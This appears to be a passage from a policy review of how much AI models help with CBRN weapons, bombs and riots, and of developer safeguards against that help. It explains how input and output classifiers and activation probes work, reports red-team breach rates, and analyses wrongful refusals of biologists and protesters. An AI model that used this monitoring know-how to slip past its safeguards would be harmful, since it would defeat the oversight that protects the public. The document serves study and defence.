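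Later models could exceed the upper limit of 2.62. Participants mostly used systems released by June 2025; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in the trial's last weeks. Participants had four hours of training in using AI and no software that let a model run laboratory equipment, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But higher test scores don't mean that 2026 models must help much more at the bench, since the 2025 models already beat experts on some tests and their users still mostly failed.

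The trial also took place in a stocked laboratory, so participants did not have to buy materials or set up equipment. They did not have to link the separate tasks into one continuous project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than usual. Without these advantages, a real attacker would succeed less often, with or without AI.

### A rule for deciding when uplift matters

Developers promise to take precautions when a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help, and they have to decide what those words mean before they see a study's results. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposed a method for doing this. It specifies in advance who counts as a non-expert, which attacks the study covers and how large a gain must be to qualify.

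For most weapon types, participants must have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field. They write a plan for an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, though the study's nuclear exercise was instead about obtaining and smuggling material. Specialists who do not know whether AI was involved then rate each stage of the plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

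The authors distinguish two kinds of help. Generative uplift is the gain from having the model while writing a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift is the gain from using it to improve a plan already written. The central test, which they call material uplift, requires for at least one measure that

M₁ − M₀ ≥ 0.10 × R, and p < 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons

where M₁ is the average rating with the model, M₀ the average without it, R the range of the rating scale and p the result of the significance test. On a likelihood scale from 0 to 100%, the gain must be at least 10 percentage points. The correction makes the significance test stricter as the number of comparisons grows, because someone who makes enough comparisons will find a few "significant" ones by luck. Both conditions must hold for generative and for revisionist uplift.

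The method adds three checks on the model's help. At least 10% of the rated sample must reach the standard of a PhD-level teacher, and more than 70% of the plans must have used technical instruction from the model. The plans' estimated chance of success must also exceed a historical benchmark. For chemical weapons, for example, a database of past incidents lists 387 plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 214 of these plots (55%), and 11 plots (3%) caused 100 or more casualties.

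Gupta and colleagues tried the method on an unreleased model with 527 participants. One group used the model from the start, another never had it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second.

| Domain | Help rated expert-level | Material uplift | Success estimates against the historical benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | Above for mass casualties, below for delivery |
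| Biological | 19% | No | Below |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Above |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | Below |

The model gave expert-level instruction in every domain, but plans improved enough to count as material uplift in only one. The developer then trained the model further against the problem, changed the content filters, and found on retesting that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

A fixed rule makes it harder for a company to explain away an awkward result, and the blind grading is also a strength. The threshold is more debatable, because an absolute gain of 10 percentage points is a high bar when success is unlikely. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, so the gain on that measure could not have reached 10 points even if the unaided plans had scored zero. A rise from 2% to 7% would more than triple the chance of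 delivery and still count as no material uplift.

The revisionist comparison has the opposite bias. The people who revised their plans had the model and four extra hours, and nobody revised without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Requiring generative uplift as well protects against this, but the discussion of the radiological result mentions only generative gains, even though the rule requires both kinds of uplift.

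Amazon used knowledge tests and a human study to evaluate Nova 2.0 Lite, a model it released (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*). A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that adds materially to public sources and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 49% at finding errors in laboratory protocols, against 34% for an older Amazon model, and 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

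Nemesys Insights then ran an exercise with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below the overall threshold but had improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans. Amazon added filters and monitoring for radiological topics and released the model. The automated tests covered only chemistry and biology, so they could not have found the radiological problem, which was the only one the human study found. Since Amazon and Nemesys were responsible for both exercises, and the exercises may overlap, their matching radiological findings should not count as independent confirmation.

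### What developers report in 2026

In February 2026, before Hong and colleagues published their results, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. They considered the early studies small, possibly unrepresentative and soon out of date. They gave more weight to Anthropic's trial of weapon-acquisition plans but asked for larger studies to confirm it. They also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each responded to the uncertainty in 2025 by adding extra safeguards to models they released. OpenAI and Anthropic said they did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their models had reached the danger level.

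In its 2026 reports, Anthropic distinguishes help with known weapons from help with new ones. It calls the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological".

| | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist |
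| Test question | Can the model significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it? | Can the model take the specialist's place? |
| Automated tests | Long virology tasks, virology questions with images, DNA design | Predicting and designing biological sequences, partly against human specialists |
| Judgment on Mythos 5.1 | Treated as having the capability | Threshold not crossed |

A novice who wants to copy a known weapon lacks knowledge that thousands of people have and that a model may well have learned. A team trying to invent a weapon instead needs good scientific judgment about things nobody has done before, and Anthropic's testers found the model weak at this. It rarely produced novel ideas, gave overoptimistic plans until someone challenged it, and presented guesses as figures. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist, and the biologists' median score was 2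 out of 4.

An exercise with a beneficial goal suggests the gap might be narrowing. Anthropic asked five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, to design a defense against an engineered crop disease in 16 hours. Two of the teams included plant-disease specialists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' work from the generalists', and one generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but no team worked without it to test this.

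Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-1 threshold, but applies the corresponding safeguards. The "treated as having" label is therefore a precaution and does not show that novices succeed with the model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification in July. In June it judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to build such weapons.

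It is unclear how much the most capable models could help people build novel weapons. In June, Anthropic called its conclusion that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are Anthropic's judgments about its own product, and they depend heavily on the opinions of a few experts.

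### Is the dangerous information already public?

The trials test Stewart's argument that a model adds little to books and the web, because their control groups could use the ordinary internet. The laboratory trial supported his argument, as the control group completed the core tasks slightly more often than the group with a model. Amazon's radiological exercises and the computer-based biology tasks gave evidence against it.

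These studies gave participants different amounts of time. Gupta and colleagues allowed six hours for a first plan, Anthropic gave its contractors up to two days, and Hong and colleagues gave novices eight weeks. A model that gathers scattered facts into one explanation helps most when the deadline is short. With more time, an attacker using a search engine might catch up, in which case the model mostly makes the work faster. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these estimates directly because the tasks also differ, so this explanation remains a guess.

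Faster progress can still matter if it keeps people from giving up. In the laboratory trial, more of the AI group started each of the later tasks and got further into them. Someone who would have quit after a week of confusing papers may continue with an AI that answers every question. The trial paid its participants, so it cannot show how many unpaid people would have given up in frustration.

A model can also be worse than a textbook, which supports the skeptics' case but which the argument about public sources tends to omit. Mythos 5.1's testers recorded scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes while others carried them forward. The people with the most to gain from AI are therefore also the least able to notice its mistakes.

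**Hands-on skill.** The laboratory trial supports the view that reading instructions does not teach people to carry them out. But 55% of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive, far more than the organizers had expected, since students usually learn the technique from a mentor. Public videos can apparently teach some practical skills quite well, so the skill barrier is lower than skeptics assume even without AI. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which concludes that experts have overstated the barrier and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially synthesized DNA. Even with accurate guidance, a novice still has to carry out the steps without spoiling the sample, which the trial also measured.

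The best reason to expect more help from models is that they can troubleshoot. A textbook describes how a procedure should go, while a model can respond to what went wrong in a particular attempt. This probably helps people with some training more than complete beginners, because trained people can describe what they saw and recognize a bad answer. Chan and colleagues make the same argument about users with basic university biology, and expect experts to gain mainly speed and breadth. A state program would gain little relative to what it can already do, but even a modest improvement could matter more because the program has the staff and equipment to use it.

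**Materials.** The laboratory trial supplied all the materials, and Anthropic's acquisition trial graded plans but did not test whether a supplier would have filled an order. No study described here shows that a model helps someone obtain a controlled material. But the historical figures suggest that the need to obtain materials stops fewer determined people than one might hope, since plotters used an agent in more than half of the recorded chemical plots. Mass casualties were far rarer, and none of the 89 biological plots in the same database reached 100 casualties.

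AI models have improved rapidly, and every skeptical finding concerns a model that has since been replaced. That is a fair reason not to rely on the 2024 results, but it doesn't by itself show that newer models would give more practical help, because the improvement has been mostly in test scores and written work. A more accurate model would directly help someone who has a wrong DNA sequence, as was often the problem in the assembly task, but better text would do little for a beginner whose hands shake.

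### Explosives and firearms

Guns and bombs kill far more people than CBRN weapons do, but researchers have studied AI's contribution to them much less. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier uplift studies, none of which concerns guns or bombs. Anthropic's assessments concentrate on chemical and biological attacks with catastrophic consequences, and most conventional attacks are too small to count as catastrophic.

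The remaining evidence is anecdotal. After a truck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police said that the driver, a US Army Special Forces soldier who died at the scene, had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. US authorities said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had researched explosives with an AI chat program.

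These cases show that attackers consult chatbots, but they cannot establish uplift, because nobody knows what the same men would have done with a search engine. One was a Special Forces soldier, so his case is poor evidence that AI makes novices dangerous. Investigators also see only the chats of people who went on to attack, not those of people who lost interest or gave up after a refusal.

The skeptical case is probably stronger for explosives and guns than for biological weapons. Military manuals and amateur publications have described explosives for decades, and in much of the United States buying a gun is easier than making one. Home manufacture matters more where gun laws are strict. People have shared files for 3D-printed guns since 2013, and a model that can explain why a print failed might help them make these guns, just as it helps people with failed experiments, though no trial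 has tested this analogy.

Even a small gain in bomb-making ability could matter, because many more people try to build bombs than attempt biological attacks. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 people a year try to build a bomb and AI raises their success rate from 10% to 11%, that adds ten bombs a year. If five people a year attempt a biological attack and AI raises their success rate from 1% to 2%, that adds one successful attack every 20 years, though that attack might kill more people than all the bombs combined. Thresholds based only on catastrophic harm will miss the harm from the additional bombs.

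Researchers could use existing methods to measure how much AI answers help. They could ask novices to write plans with and without a model and have bomb-disposal officers grade the plans blind, as Gupta and colleagues did for CBRN weapons. Such a trial would not show whether novices who wrote better plans could carry them out.

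## Can AI answers help cause public disorder?

Rioting takes much less technical knowledge than building a bomb, so a chatbot's factual answers are less useful to rioters than to weapon-makers. AI could contribute more to disorder by arguing with people one at a time, or by producing inflammatory posts and pictures in bulk. Experiments show that chatbots can change opinions, and researchers have collected thousands of pieces of extremist propaganda made with AI, but nobody has shown that chatbot persuasion or AI-made propaganda led to a riot. In the best-documented recent case, the British riots of summer 2024, false claims online helped the violence spread, but there is little evidence that AI made much difference.

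### Practical information

Someone who wants to join or organize a riot might ask a chatbot where people are gathering, what to bring and how the police are likely to respond. The organizers of a peaceful march need most of the same information, and so does a shopkeeper deciding whether to close early.

No trial has measured how much AI answers help people cause public disorder, but what investigators know about rioters suggests that a lack of information seldom stops them. *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*, by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports that most people who took part in the 2024 riots lived locally. It cites interviews by the Children's Commissioner for England in which many of the children involved described a split-second decision to go and see what was happening, which required no plan. Other people did organize, but they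 used Telegram and WhatsApp groups, where they only needed to share a time and a place.

A chatbot could be more useful to a lone attacker who targets a crowd, because he may prepare for weeks and lack one particular fact. As with bomb-makers, though, the evidence on such attackers is only anecdotal.

Wrong answers may be a bigger problem than useful ones. After an attack on a train at Huntingdon in November 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and Google's AI search summaries presented fake imagery as showing the attack. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, classed this case as only narrowly inaccurate, since there had been an attack. A chatbot that confidently named the wrong culprit would be more dangerous, because the central rumor of the 2024 riots misidentified a killer.

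### Persuasion in conversation

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned them to a human persuader, to an AI model instructed to persuade by providing information, or to a control chat on a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

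| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement they achieved, against the control chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

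The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved. Participants could hardly tell which partners had misled them. The most worrying result for incitement is that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, which suggests that a chatbot can persuade people with falsehoods.

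The fourth experiment tested behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

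These results are weak evidence that AI answers could lead to violence. Giving away part of a small bonus is cheap, legal and admirable, whereas throwing a brick at a police officer risks injury and prison. Earlier work by members of the same team found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action. The participants had also agreed to talk to a stranger for money, and the AI argued for policy positions but did not try to stir up hatred or recruit anyone.

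The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already leaned toward the proposal (3.7 points) than among those who leaned against it (8.7 points). This may be partly because supporters' views had less room to change. Even so, most potential rioters presumably share the grievance already, so skill at persuading opponents is of limited use on them.

But some of these findings are less reassuring than they seem. An average over thousands of participants reveals little about the rare person who might act, and one person is enough to cause some kinds of harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the example of the gunman who acted on "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory about a supposed child sex ring in the United States. The effects had mostly gone after several months, but riots tend to follow their trigger within days, so an opinion that lasts only a week may still contribute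 to one.

### Mass production

AI also makes it easy to produce many versions of the same message, translate it and illustrate it. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes how Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that monitors terrorist use of the internet, analyzed more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. The analysis found that these groups were using AI to produce propaganda in many languages, create synthetic media tailored to particular audiences, and alter existing material to avoid detection. Platforms share digital fingerprints of known propaganda so that each can block copies, but a sufficiently altered version no longer matches. Alexe also reports that jihadist channels have used generative AI for interactive recruitment.

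These findings show that extremists use the tools and that the fingerprint problem gives them a practical advantage, but not that the propaganda recruited more people than older propaganda did, because a count of items found in extremist spaces mostly measures what committed extremists show each other.

AI companies have evidence that outside researchers lack, because they can read users' chats. Hackenburg and colleagues, citing Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 among other sources, say that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to exchange text messages with voters and others they hope to sway. If so, people are already trying to do roughly what the experiments did, but outside the laboratory. Company reports are better evidence of attempts than of results, because a company usually cannot follow a message to the person it was supposed to influence. The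 company also chooses which cases to publish and cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 items that had reached the public and that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated between January 2025 and March 2026 because of suspected AI involvement. They judged that 46 had real potential to contribute to harm, such as fraud, damage to health or social unrest, and that the other 66 had little or none. In 24 of those 66 cases too few people believed the claim, in 19 the subject was trivial, and in 17 the claim was only slightly wrong. In the remaining six, the people who believed the claim had no means or motive to act on it.

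An item's view count was a poor guide to its potential for harm. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no such potential. One item the researchers linked to unrest was an image, which Elon Musk shared in February 2025, of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital. No such incident took place. The researchers don't claim that this image caused violence, but they argue that repeated exposure makes a false claim more believable, and that stories about threatening outsiders have contributed to mob violence elsewhere, for example in India.

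The study measures potential harm, and its sample consists of whatever fact-checkers chose to check. Full Fact was also certain of AI involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases. The figures can't show how common such content is or whether it does more harm than ordinary fakes. They do suggest that producing more false content won't increase harm proportionally, because most of it fails for reasons unrelated to how it was made.

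### The UK riots of summer 2024

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in a knife attack in Southport, in northwest England. Violence broke out the next day and spread to more than 20 other places. Crowds often targeted mosques and migrants. By January 2025 the police had made 1,804 arrests and prosecutors had charged 1,071 people.

Within hours of the murders, posts falsely claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker and gave him an invented name. The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law limited what else they could reveal about a suspect under 18. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X in the following 12 days. X counts an impression each time a post appears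 on a screen, so this total includes repeat views and views from abroad.

The invented name appeared in X's list of trending topics and among TikTok's suggested searches, so the companies' software showed it to people who had not looked for it. The committee concluded that online activity, including recommendation algorithms that amplified harmful content, "played a key part in driving the unrest and violence". In a letter quoted in *Spatial and temporal analysis of political violence in the United States* (2025), Ofcom, the communications regulator, also saw a "clear connection" between online activity and the violence.

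A witness from a migrants' rights charity disagreed with blaming the platforms alone. He asked the committee whether anyone would have blamed the pigeons when pigeons carried messages. The comparison is fair about where the anger came from, but platforms, unlike pigeons, choose which messages each person sees.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, blamed a wider range of causes, including social deprivation, austerity, political decisions on migration and falling trust in the police. It found no compelling evidence that any group had planned the disorder, but considered harmful online posts an aggravating influence that "served as a call to arms for large groups of disillusioned people". The Children's Commissioner found that her conversations with children did not support the view that misinformation or racism had drawn them into the disorder. But children made up only about 8% of those arrested,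 and adults may have had different reasons.

The inspectorate and the committee disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The committee studied technology and the inspectorate studied policing, but both accept that the murders and existing grievances came first and that online posts then made matters worse. They disagree about how much worse, which neither could measure because nobody can observe what would have happened that summer without the posts.

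**AI-generated material.** The committee reported, citing written evidence from two researchers, that people had used generative AI to spread misleading content and to get algorithms to promote certain posts. The London School of Economics video *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025) makes a much stronger claim, which is hard to reconcile with the order of events. The rumor that circulated in the first hours consisted of a name, a religion and an immigration status, which anyone could type without AI. AI images may have added to the anger at later gatherings.

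Local conditions and local policing may have mattered more. Essex Police set up a misinformation desk, which found that up to 35 protests discussed online were not real, and the force quickly told local people. The force believes this helped Essex avoid the serious disorder seen elsewhere, though other areas without such a desk also stayed quiet.

### A new capacity, or the same old bottleneck?

People who fear a new capacity for incitement can concede most of this about 2024, because their argument is about what has changed since. Propagandists have always had too few staff to reach all their targets, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI removes this limit. An organizer could assign a tireless, well-informed AI companion to every angry person who replied to a post. Private conversations would also be harder to counter than public rumors. The Essex officers could correct false posts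 because they could see them, but nobody outside a private chat would know that it needed correcting. The Commons committee also warned that generative AI could make the next misinformation crisis more dangerous.

Skeptics reply that someone must first get the angry person to talk to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this objection to their findings. They note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more. They add that platforms restrict who can contact their users, and that it is hard to hold people's attention for 14 minutes without paying them. The 2024 riots also support the skeptics. A crude rumor reached millions because a terrible crime had made people want an explanation and platforms promoted the rumor. Better writing would hardly have spread it further.

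So far, the skeptics have the stronger argument about disorder on the scale of 2024. But their argument assumes that producing content and distributing it are separate, and chatbots are beginning to do both. Hundreds of millions of people already use a general-purpose chatbot every week, and X users ask Grok to settle public arguments. If such a chatbot gave many people the same false account on the night of a murder, it would both create and spread the falsehood, with no propagandist involved. The Huntingdon error was a minor example. Developers can reduce this risk by making their chatbots decline to guess about breaking news.

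### Thinner evidence than for weapons

Uplift trials can test some of the steps toward a weapon, but there is no good equivalent for a riot. A riot has no set procedure for trial participants to attempt, and researchers could not ethically try to start one. The available measurements cover opinions, small donations and numbers of posts, which are all several steps away from violence.

Real-world evidence doesn't fill the gap, because the messages that precede a riot often also circulate in towns where no riot follows. Researchers could compare those towns with the ones that had riots, but they would need data on who saw which messages, and the major platforms restrict access to it.

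Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem an "evidence dilemma". Developers chose caution for biological weapons, but the case for caution is weaker for public disorder, because the harm is smaller and restrictions would limit more lawful speech. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models requires signatories to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", but there is no agreed test for whether a model makes riots more likely.

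### What counts as disorder

Measures against riots can easily spread to protests. The British government's National Risk Register, as quoted by HMICFRS, states that peaceful protests "are not considered a form of public disorder". English law also defines the serious offenses by violence. Under the Public Order Act 1986, a riot requires at least 12 people using or threatening unlawful violence for a common purpose, and violent disorder requires at least three people using or threatening it. But the Act also covers threatening or abusive words likely to cause someone alarm or distress, so a chatbot told to refuse anything connected with public-order offenses could refuse to help write a rude protest sign. Other countries have even broader rules. China, for example, forbids AI-generated content that undermines social stability.

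Officials can also overestimate the danger of disorder. In January 2026, the chief of West Midlands Police apologized after his force used an AI error to justify a ban on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, according to a *Guardian* article that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite. The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, sees a similar danger in blaming the 2024 riots on online speech. It contrasted the inspectorate's findings with the prime minister's statement that the violence was "clearly whipped up online". The inspectors' remark about a "call to arms" partly supports his claim, but the campaigners are right that governments tend to restrict speech when they see it as the main cause of riots.

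Harmful leaflets are also rare, so even an accurate filter can block many more lawful ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a chatbot helps write a million protest leaflets a year and that ten of them contribute to a riot. A filter that caught nine of those ten and wrongly blocked only 2% of the rest would block about 20,000 lawful leaflets. The rioters could still write their own.

A narrower rule would have the model refuse only when someone wants to threaten or attack people or property, or to urge others to do so. That would leave nearly all protest alone, but it would also have missed the most damaging message of summer 2024, a false statement, with no call to action, about who had committed a crime.

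## How can a developer stop a model giving dangerous information?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can make weapons information slow and laborious to extract, although people with enough skill and time can still evade the safeguards. Developers used to rely mainly on training models to refuse dangerous requests, but since 2025 leading companies have added classifiers, monitoring and access rules. Anthropic reports that its newest classifiers increase computing by about 1% and refuse one request in 2,000. Biologists are refused far more often than other people. The same methods are poorly suited to preventing public disorder, because nobody can list the facts that cause a riot. Most of the evidence that these controls work comes from the companies that built them.

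### What the model learns

The earliest control is to filter the training text. Usually a program scores each document for risk and discards the riskiest. To test the filter, the developer gives the same questions to models trained with and without it. A good filter lowers the model's test scores on hazardous topics without changing the others. But filtering removes the knowledge for everyone, so a vaccine laboratory can't get it back by proving who it is. Filtering matters more for models that anyone can download, because a company that controls every conversation has more selective tools.

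A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests by writing a policy, gathering requests that test it, and rewarding replies that follow it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a biology policy with three levels for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs. Weaponization means help that hardly anyone would want for a legitimate purpose, such as improving an attack plan. High-risk dual-use biology means help that would let someone design, alter, grow, stabilize or release a self-replicating agent, even if they are making a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology means general explanations that would not get anyone started in a laboratory. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and to keep its replies on high-risk topics too general to act on, but the model should still answer a student who asks how viruses replicate.

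To test this training, OpenAI used prompts from people with biosafety-related doctorates who had tried to extract forbidden material. The model replied safely to 87.9% of these prompts, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not consider dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards. On a sample of risky prompts that resembled real traffic, the model replied safely to 96.9% and o4-mini to 90.5%. OpenAI relies on its other safeguards to catch the remaining unsafe replies.

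These scores don't count wrongful refusals, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Wrongful refusals need their own tests, and they occur in unexpected places. On a test of social bias, the same model did worse than o3 largely because it refused multiple-choice questions that it had enough information to answer.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier works outside the model, so it can catch a dangerous answer that the model's training failed to prevent. The best-documented ones come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of rules in ordinary language, which they called a constitution. It is separate from the document that guides Claude's general behavior. In chemistry, for example, the rules permitted explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but restricted help with acquiring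 and purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. A language model wrote example conversations for each rule, and software translated and rephrased them for variety. The researchers trained the classifiers on these examples and a large stock of harmless text. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. The second scored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stopped it if the score crossed a threshold. On test attacks that were not in the classifiers' training data, the model refused 14% without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers used 23.7% more computing and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal in every 260 requests.

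Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both the computation and the refusals. They replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, since many answers make sense only in context. That worked better but took 50% more computation, so they put a check that needs little computation in front of it.

The cheap check is a probe. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that it normally discards. The probe multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results:

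score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations for the current token, w the list of weights and b a constant. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so that one alarming word does not condemn a harmless answer. The model has already computed a, which makes the probe almost free. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for running even a small separate classifier.

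If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. In a month-long trial that ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Refusals on live traffic | Serious breaches that testers found |
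|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A serious breach here is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. Computing use clearly fell by a large amount, but the gain in security is less certain because there were so few breaches. If the newest design had been as weak as the oldest, testers would have found 3.7 breaches on average in 198,000 attempts, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The team also changed the questions and the testers' rewards between some of the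 trials.

Anthropic's announcement reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the team's later version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new architecture. The announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, while the paper counts all refusals.

### Who bears the wrongful refusals

The refusal rate across all traffic is a poor guide to how often scientists are refused, because most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens. Suppose that advanced biology made up 1% of requests and that the classifiers blocked one in 20 of those and nothing else. The overall refusal rate would be 0.05%, but a biologist who asked 20 such questions a day would be refused about once a day.

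Tests on biology questions suggest that the real burden could be heavier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results for the classifiers it was preparing for Claude Opus 4. For every prompt from an internal trial of attack planning, they blocked either the prompt or the model's reply. They also blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic counts as evidence of good coverage. But that test excludes clearly hazardous material, and a virologist who asked its questions would have been refused nearly three times in four.

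In another experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on newly discovered attacks. Attacks succeeded far less often afterward, but the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks more harmless biology in the training examples would reduce these wrongful blocks. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

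OpenAI says it chose in advance to flag more harmless conversations so that it would miss fewer dangerous ones. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges where each one falls in the three-level policy. On a test set that resembled ordinary traffic, the classifier found 96.0% of the biology conversations (its recall), and 73.7% of the conversations it flagged were about biology (its precision). On a deliberately hard set that biologists had labeled, the reasoning model's recall was 83.8% and its precision 64.7%, so about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. That precision figure doesn't apply to daily use, where dangerous requests are much rarer but harmless ones are usually easier to recognize.

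### Monitoring across conversations and account bans

Some misuse becomes visible only over many conversations. Anthropic designed its safeguards on the assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, which gives the company time to notice. It therefore runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations. These cannot take back an answer that somebody has already read, but they can be more accurate because no user is waiting for them. Anthropic uses them to find breaches that the live classifiers missed and to estimate how many legitimate requests those classifiers block. OpenAI also scans users' conversations with its agent, and specialists in biological threats help review suspicious cases.

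Monitoring reduces lawful users' privacy, because a stranger may read their questions about a disease or a medicine. Limits on how long a company keeps conversations protect these users, but also leave monitors less history to search. It is hard to measure how well monitoring works, since nobody knows how many dangerous users it missed. As a partial solution, Anthropic pays outside testers to attack the system and checks whether its monitors notice them, though real attackers may behave differently from people competing for a reward.

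When a company finds misuse, it can close the account. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI banned users who had sought information about biological weapons and poisons, without telling the police. A mistaken ban harms a legitimate user much more than a mistaken refusal, because it takes away the whole service. OpenAI tries to recognize people who return under another account, but a banned user can still go to a competitor. The investigation found similar requests on Claude, Gemini and Grok. A count of closed accounts is a poor measure of success, because it rises when misuse grows as well as when detection improves.

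### Wider access for verified researchers

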